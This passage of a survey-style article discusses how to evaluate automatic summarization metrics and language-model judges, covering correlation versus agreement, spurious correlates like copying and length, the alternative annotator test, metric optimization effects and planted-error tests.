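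*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 metrics and several judge models on seven datasets. It focuses on evaluation without references, so ROUGE and BERTScore presumably compare the summary with the source document. The table shows Kendall's tau for SummEval and two collections of longer documents. SummaC uses an inference model to check whether the document supports the summary. The judges are three open language models that vote on each score.

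| Metric | SummEval, accuracy | Scientific papers, accuracy | Government reports, accuracy | Government reports, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.52 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| SummaC | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Three judges | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The judges lead on SummEval but trail SummaC by 0.30 on scientific papers and do no better than chance on the coverage of government reports. BERTScore has a moderate positive correlation in the first two columns and a negative one in the last two. A metric chosen for its SummEval results could therefore be a bad choice for government reports.

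The individual figures are much less certain than the overall contrast. The scientific and government collections each have 12 systems and 17 documents. The Fisher formula gives a confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.59 for SummaC's correlation of 0.21.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the judges' failures to document length, which they put at about 27,000 words. They appear to have counted characters rather than words, since they also report that the one-sentence summaries of XSum articles average 105 "words". The long documents would then have roughly 4,500 words, which many language models can read in full, so length alone is a less convincing explanation.

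The results on their new collection of patent summaries look more encouraging, with a tau of 1.00 for accuracy under two ways of combining the judges. Six models wrote the summaries, but the published coefficients are consistent with a ranking of only five systems. If only five were ranked, a tau of 1.00 means that ten pairs were ordered correctly.

### Summaries for a particular reader

The standard datasets also don't account for the reader. SummEval's raters judged whether a summary contained the important points of an article, but which points are important depends on who is reading and why. Dai and colleagues note that recent datasets almost never test whether a summary helps someone complete a task. They recommend starting from the people who will use the summaries and the decisions they need to make.

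Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, tried a version of this with 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students. The volunteers described their background and asked questions from their own work. For each question, a system retrieved ten paper abstracts, and two language models each wrote two summaries, one with the volunteer's profile and one without. The volunteers then made 420 comparisons between pairs of summaries, choosing one or rejecting both.

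No metric agreed with the readers much better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.03 to 0.17 for the traditional metrics and from −0.18 to 0.16 for the judge models. Two measures that checked a summary against the reader's profile also did no better than chance, with values between −0.15 and −0.09.

Range restriction probably doesn't explain this, because readers had clear preferences even though two capable models wrote all the summaries. In the first round, readers chose DeepSeek-V3.1 over Llama 3.3 in 73 percent of the decided comparisons between the two. With DeepSeek, they also tended to prefer the summary written for their profile. A useful metric should have detected at least the difference between the models.

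The test was unusually unfair to the reference-based metrics. Cachola and colleagues had no human-written summaries, so they used the titles of the ten retrieved papers as the reference. ROUGE therefore measured how many words a summary shared with a list of titles. One of the two judge models was Llama 3.3, which had also written half of the summaries. A bias toward its own summaries could explain why most of its agreement scores were below zero.

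It is also unclear how well any metric could have done. Cachola and colleagues did not measure agreement between readers, because people with different needs should disagree. No reader judged the same pair twice either, so each reader's consistency is unknown. Asking the volunteers to repeat some comparisons a few weeks later would provide an estimate of it.

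## What a high correlation can hide

Fabbri and colleagues tested established metrics and a few simple counts against SummEval's expert ratings. Two of the counts correlate with the consistency ratings even though they don't check facts. Extractive density, which measures how much of a summary consists of long runs of words from the article, has a system-level tau of 0.65 with consistency. That is higher than ROUGE-1's 0.53, and only ROUGE-3 and the recall version of BERTScore do better. Summary length has a tau of 0.43.

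### Copying as a stand-in for accuracy

Density is the average length of the copied run to which each word of the summary belongs, with 0 for words outside any run. For a summary of $|S|$ words with copied runs $f$,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_f |f|^2$$

A 20-word summary that copies one run of 12 words and another of 4 has a density of (144 + 16)/20 = 8. If it copies the same 16 words in four runs of 4, its density is 3.2. Coverage, the share of the summary's words that also appear in the article, is 0.8 in both cases.

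Density does well on SummEval because of which systems it includes. The four extractive systems have the highest consistency ratings, and GPT-2 and Improve-abs have by far the lowest. Ranking the extractive systems first, those two last, and the other 11 in between orders 74 of the 136 pairs correctly. A metric that did only this and guessed the other pairs would get 105 right on average, for a tau of 0.54, slightly above ROUGE-1's. Density should put the extractive systems at the top because they copy whole sentences, and Improve-abs low because its developers rewarded it for new wording.

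Among systems that all rewrite the article, copying is a much weaker sign of accuracy, because faithful paraphrases and invented claims both have low density.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, call a measure a spurious correlate if it tracks human ratings on the data at hand but would stop doing so on a carefully chosen test set. In their example, chatbot replies are either professionally written or ungrammatical nonsense, so a grammar checker would appear to measure conversation quality very well.

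They then compared density with two trained metrics that check whether a summary is faithful to its article. FactCC was trained on article sentences that software had altered, and DAE on human labels for individual words and grammatical links. On individual SummEval summaries, density correlated with the expert ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC. FactCC's Spearman correlation was 0.36 with the ratings and 0.59 with density, and DAE's was 0.38 with the ratings and 0.76 with density.

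Durmus and colleagues take this as a sign that both metrics may rely on copying. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because more than 1,300 of the 1,600 summaries have full marks for consistency. A metric that never gives two summaries the same score has to rank those tied summaries, so its Spearman correlation with the consistency ratings cannot exceed about 0.68, however accurate it is. Its correlation with density is not limited in this way, because density has no such large group of ties.

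Their comparison of systems avoids this difficulty. The table shows how often each measure ranked two systems in the same order as the experts did, first for all pairs and then for pairs of systems that copy little (density below 30) and are mostly accurate (consistency above 4.5).

| Measure | All pairs | Abstractive, accurate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 57% | 27% |
| Density | 81% | 40% |
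| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained metric | 85% | 59% |

The three measures that seemed best do worse than guessing in the group that includes the best modern summarizers. Range restriction must explain part of the fall, because the consistency ratings in this group all lie between 4.65 and 4.96. At most nine of SummEval's abstractive systems have a consistency rating above 4.5, which makes at most 36 pairs, and a result of 38 or 40 percent on so few pairs is compatible with guessing. Coverage's 27 percent is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that the systems in this group that copy more words are slightly less accurate.

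Durmus and colleagues tried to fix this with the metric in the last row. They trained it to predict faithfulness and penalized it whenever a second predictor could recover a summary's density from the metric's internal representation. Its correlation with density fell to 0.28. It scored 59 percent, or about 21 of 36 pairs, which is clearly better than the others here but still not reliable.

The problem also occurs with chatbot replies. On one of three collections of replies, a combination of length and perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) matched human ratings significantly better than any of the trained metrics.

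### Does the judge reward length?

A judge model could use the same kind of shortcut. Narayanan found that the 32-billion-parameter judge's scores correlate with summary length on SummEval, where length varies widely between systems. The judge might therefore separate the systems simply by giving longer summaries higher scores.

To test this, Narayanan removed the part of the scores predicted by the logarithm of length and remeasured how much of the variation lay between systems. The share fell from 39.5 to 36.9 percent for the judge and from 26.5 to 26.1 percent for the experts. Because about 93 percent of the judge's original share remained, length isn't the main reason its scores separate the systems.

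This check concerns how far apart the judge puts the systems. It doesn't tell us how much of the judge's average correlation of 0.55 with the experts is due to length. A partial correlation would:

$$r_{jh\cdot L} = \frac{r_{jh} - r_{jL}\,r_{hL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{jL}^2)(1-r_{hL}^2)}}$$

$j$ stands for the judge's scores, $h$ for the human ratings and $L$ for the logarithm of length. If the judge's correlation with length were 0.3 and the experts' 0.2 (invented figures), controlling for length would lower the correlation between judge and experts from 0.55 to 0.52. This control can be too strict, because a longer summary may deserve a higher relevance mark for containing more of the important points, and the formula removes that credit too. Copying would need a separate check.

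### A perfect correlation with the wrong marks

Suppose a judge model gives every summary two points more than the raters do:

| Summary | Raters | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 5 |

The judge's mean is also two points higher, so each summary's deviation from the mean is the same for the judge as for the raters. Pearson's coefficient depends only on those deviations, and it is 1. The order is the same too, so Spearman's coefficient and tau-b are also 1. In general, for any constant $a$ and any positive $b$,

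$$r(h,\; a + b\,m) = r(h, m)$$

If a news site published only summaries that scored 4 or higher, it would publish none of the five using the raters' scores but three using the judge's. Krippendorff's alpha, unlike correlation, reflects this disagreement. The squared difference between the two scores for each summary is 4, and the average squared difference between any two of the ten scores in the table is also 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/4 = 0, which means that the judge and the raters agree no better than chance, even though their scores correlate perfectly.

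Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a mismatch of this kind on SummEval. The experts' majority mark for consistency was 5 for 89 percent of summaries, but most of the six judge models tested gave a 5 to only about 30 percent. A site that required a 5 from one of these judges would reject summaries that most experts had given a 5, and these would make up at least 59 percent of all summaries.

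When a judge's marks are shifted relative to human ratings, a developer can often correct them with a rescaling fitted to a small set of human-rated summaries. The developer then needs to test the pass mark on different summaries, counting how many bad ones pass and how many good ones fail. Correlation is useful for deciding whether to try the rescaling.

### A bonus for one system

A metric that overrates one system's summaries can change the ranking of systems, unlike one that adds the same number of points to every summary. For example, a metric could exactly match the experts' average coherence ratings for all 17 SummEval systems except T5, which it rates 0.3 too high. T5 would rise from fifth place to first, ahead of BART, which the experts rated higher. The metric's Pearson correlation with the experts would still be 0.99 and its tau-b 0.94. Only four pairs of systems would be in the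 wrong order, but all four involve T5, so anyone who used the metric to decide whether T5 is the best summarizer would get the wrong answer.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that reference-free metrics inherently favor certain systems. Such a metric implicitly defines the ideal summary of each article as the one that would score highest, so it should give higher scores to systems whose outputs resemble that summary. They tested this with QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and from the summary, then checks whether each text answers the other's questions. For every article, they assembled a summary with a very high QuestEval score and used it in place of the human reference in the metric QAEval. The resulting system scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.88 with QuestEval's on SummEval and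 RealSumm.

Resembling the metric's ideal is a fault only if the ideal is poor, and an example from translation shows that it can be. In one German sentence, a man is not ill but only has a bad hangover. The word for hangover, "Kater", also means tomcat. The metric Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, and higher scores are supposed to be better. It gave −0.4 to a version in which the man has "one powerful cat" and −1.6 to the correct human translation.

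Deutsch and colleagues also found that QuestEval scores nearly all the systems in SummEval and RealSumm higher than the human references. They interpret this as a bias against human writing, but SummEval's experts also rated most systems above the references, so QuestEval's scores may be correct on that dataset. It is also uncertain how often such biases change a ranking. A 2021 study by Agrawal and colleagues found no evidence that Prism-src ranks systems similar to its own model too high. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if it did no harm in that case.

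These experiments predate prompted judge models. In their review, Oliva and colleagues list a bias toward familiar text in such judges, citing a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues. SummEval can't show whether a current judge overrates its own model family, because all of its systems date from 2017 to 2019. A judge could do extremely well on SummEval and still be a poor choice for comparing its developer's newest model with a competitor's. To check for this, someone would have to collect human ratings of both models' summaries and compare the judge's average error on each. In the T5 example, the average errors would be 0 for the other 16 systems and 0.3 for T5, which makes the problem much easier to notice than a correlation of 0.99 does.

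### Metrics as training targets

A metric's errors matter more when a developer uses it to choose a system's outputs or to train the system. Suppose again that a score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If the metric's correlation with quality is $r$, then a summary that scores $g$ points above average is expected to be only $r^2 g$ points better than average. With a correlation of 0.5, three quarters of the summary's lead over the average score is expected to be error. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates therefore selects for the metric's errors as well as for quality.

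That calculation assumes that the errors stay the same size, but optimization can make them larger. A published correlation describes summaries that existing systems wrote, and optimizing for high scores may produce unusual texts on which nobody has tested the metric.

Deutsch and colleagues built summaries to score well on QuestEval, without any training. Starting from an empty summary, they repeatedly added the article sentence that raised the score most, until the summary reached a set length. On both SummEval and RealSumm, this procedure scored higher on QuestEval than every existing system, but on RealSumm its summaries were among the worst by ROUGE-2. No people rated them, so the evidence that they are bad is indirect, though ROUGE-2 agreed well with RealSumm's human scores in earlier tests. In a similar experiment on German-to-English translation, researchers picked the candidate output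 that scored best on the metric COMET-QE. This raised the score by 38 percent over the best competition entry, but other metrics rated optimized translations as average or worse in many cases.

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that researchers should use reference-free metrics to diagnose a system's behavior and reference-based ones to measure progress. References offer some protection because a system that doesn't have the reference can't search for the text that matches it best. But developers can still train on reference-based scores, as they did with Fast-abs-rl, which scored well on ROUGE-L but poorly on coherence. A fair final comparison should at least use a different metric from the one used in training, and people should check some of the outputs.

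### Pairwise accuracy with ties

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to correlation. One keeps the idea of comparing pairs but gives credit for ties. In their 2023 paper, Deutsch and colleagues define pairwise accuracy as

$$\text{acc} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

where $T_{hm}$ counts the pairs that tie for both the raters and the metric, and the other symbols are the same as for tau-b. The result is simply the share of pairs that the metric gets right. It is defined even if all the scores are equal, so no article drops out of the average.

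Metrics with decimal scores rarely produce ties, so Deutsch and colleagues add a step called tie calibration to compare them fairly. It searches for the threshold $\epsilon$ that gives the highest accuracy when score differences of up to $\epsilon$ count as ties. In the six-item example given earlier, the raters tied four items and one metric ranked all six from 0 to 5. With $\epsilon = 1$, that metric matches three of the human ties but loses two pairs it had ordered correctly, so it gets 10 of the 15 pairs right instead of 9.

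The choice of measure affected the rankings of real metrics. On English-to-German translations, a judge based on GPT-4 ranked first of 18 by tau-b and sixth by calibrated accuracy. However, a metric that gave every translation the same score reached an accuracy of 0.534, because human raters scored over half of the pairs as ties, and the best metric reached only 0.605. On SummEval's consistency ratings, where 67 percent of pairs tie, a judge that always answered 5 would have an accuracy of about 0.67. Reporting accuracy separately for tied and untied pairs, as Deutsch and colleagues suggest, would show that this judge got every untied pair wrong.

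The best threshold may not carry over to other data. It changed considerably between 2021 and 2022 on Chinese-to-English translations, probably because the share of ties in the human ratings rose from 23 to 41 percent. Accuracy also depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't fall when a judge marks everything two points too high.

### Can the judge replace a rater?

The alternative annotator test does penalize such a judge, because it is based on the marks themselves. Calderon and colleagues designed it for at least three raters and recommend 50 to 100 items. Each rater is left out in turn, and the test measures whether the judge or the absent rater is closer to the remaining raters. If three experts give 5, 4 and 4 and the judge gives 4, the judge is closer than the first expert and ties with each of the other two. A tie counts for both sides.

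Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as rater $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats rater $j$ if a statistical test, corrected for multiple comparisons, supports

$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is than the raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

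On SummEval as a whole, none of the six judge models passed without examples in the prompt. GPT-4o had the highest Pearson correlation, 0.54, but beat none of the three experts. Showing the models four rated examples brought their scores closer to the experts', and two of them then passed in tests on samples of 100 items. By dimension, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency.

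SummEval may be an unusually hard test for a judge because the judge scores summaries without the second round that brought the experts' marks closer together.

The test can also be too easy. On consistency, a judge that always answers 5 at least ties with the expert left out whenever the majority mark is 5, which is 89 percent of the time. Even if it lost on all the remaining items, the expert's lead would be 0.11, within the allowance of 0.2. Mistral 7B behaved much like this judge. It was the only model that gave mostly 5s and the only one to do well on consistency, although its correlation over all four dimensions was just 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare marks, so that flawed summaries count as much as flawless ones.

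A high correlation can also hide a bias toward one system. If a judge overrates one of SummEval's 16 systems, the bias affects only about 6 percent of the items. Repeating the test for each system would help if there are enough ratings.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, doesn't require the same people to rate every item. It draws several human ratings per item at random, replaces one with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge passes if the disagreement, 1 minus alpha, rises by no more than a tenth. For example, if the raters' alpha is 0.70, it can fall no lower than 0.67. The result must also hold when the items are resampled.

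Across 18 judge models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the raters. Both tests also use the panel as the standard, so passing against SummEval's crowdworkers would mean something quite different from passing against its experts.

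### Deliberately damaged summaries

Planted errors can test both human raters and metrics, and testing a metric this way requires no human ratings. The tester takes a good summary, damages it in one way, and checks whether the score falls. Swapping two names should lower a consistency score, and shuffling the sentences should lower a coherence score. According to Durmus and colleagues, *GO FIGURE*, a 2021 framework by Gabriel and colleagues, examines the sensitivity and robustness of factuality metrics as well as their correlation with human judgments.

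Changing a summary and scoring it again exposes weaknesses that a correlation can hide. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it gives "Bayern beat Porto" and "Porto beat Bayern" the same score, and shuffling a summary's sentences doesn't change the score. ROUGE-1's positive correlations with consistency and coherence on SummEval must therefore come from other differences between the systems.

Tests of a consistency metric should include harmless edits as a control. Suppose a 12-word summary copies all its words in a row from the article, which gives it a density of 12. If someone replaces the sixth word, runs of 5 and 6 words remain, and the density drops to (25 + 36)/12 ≈ 5.1. If the new word is a false name, the drop could look like error detection, but an accurate synonym would lower density just as much. A sound consistency metric should respond to the false name and hardly change for the synonym.

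The alterations chosen for a test can favor particular metrics. FactCC was trained on automatically altered sentences, so it should do well on a test with the same kinds of alterations, regardless of how well it detects summarizers' actual errors. Those errors are often subtler than a swapped name. For example, a summarizer may copy a sentence correctly but put it in a misleading context. The test also doesn't measure how much an error matters to readers. A metric might give a lower score for both a wrong date and a wrong winner, but only people can tell us which mistake is worse and by how much.
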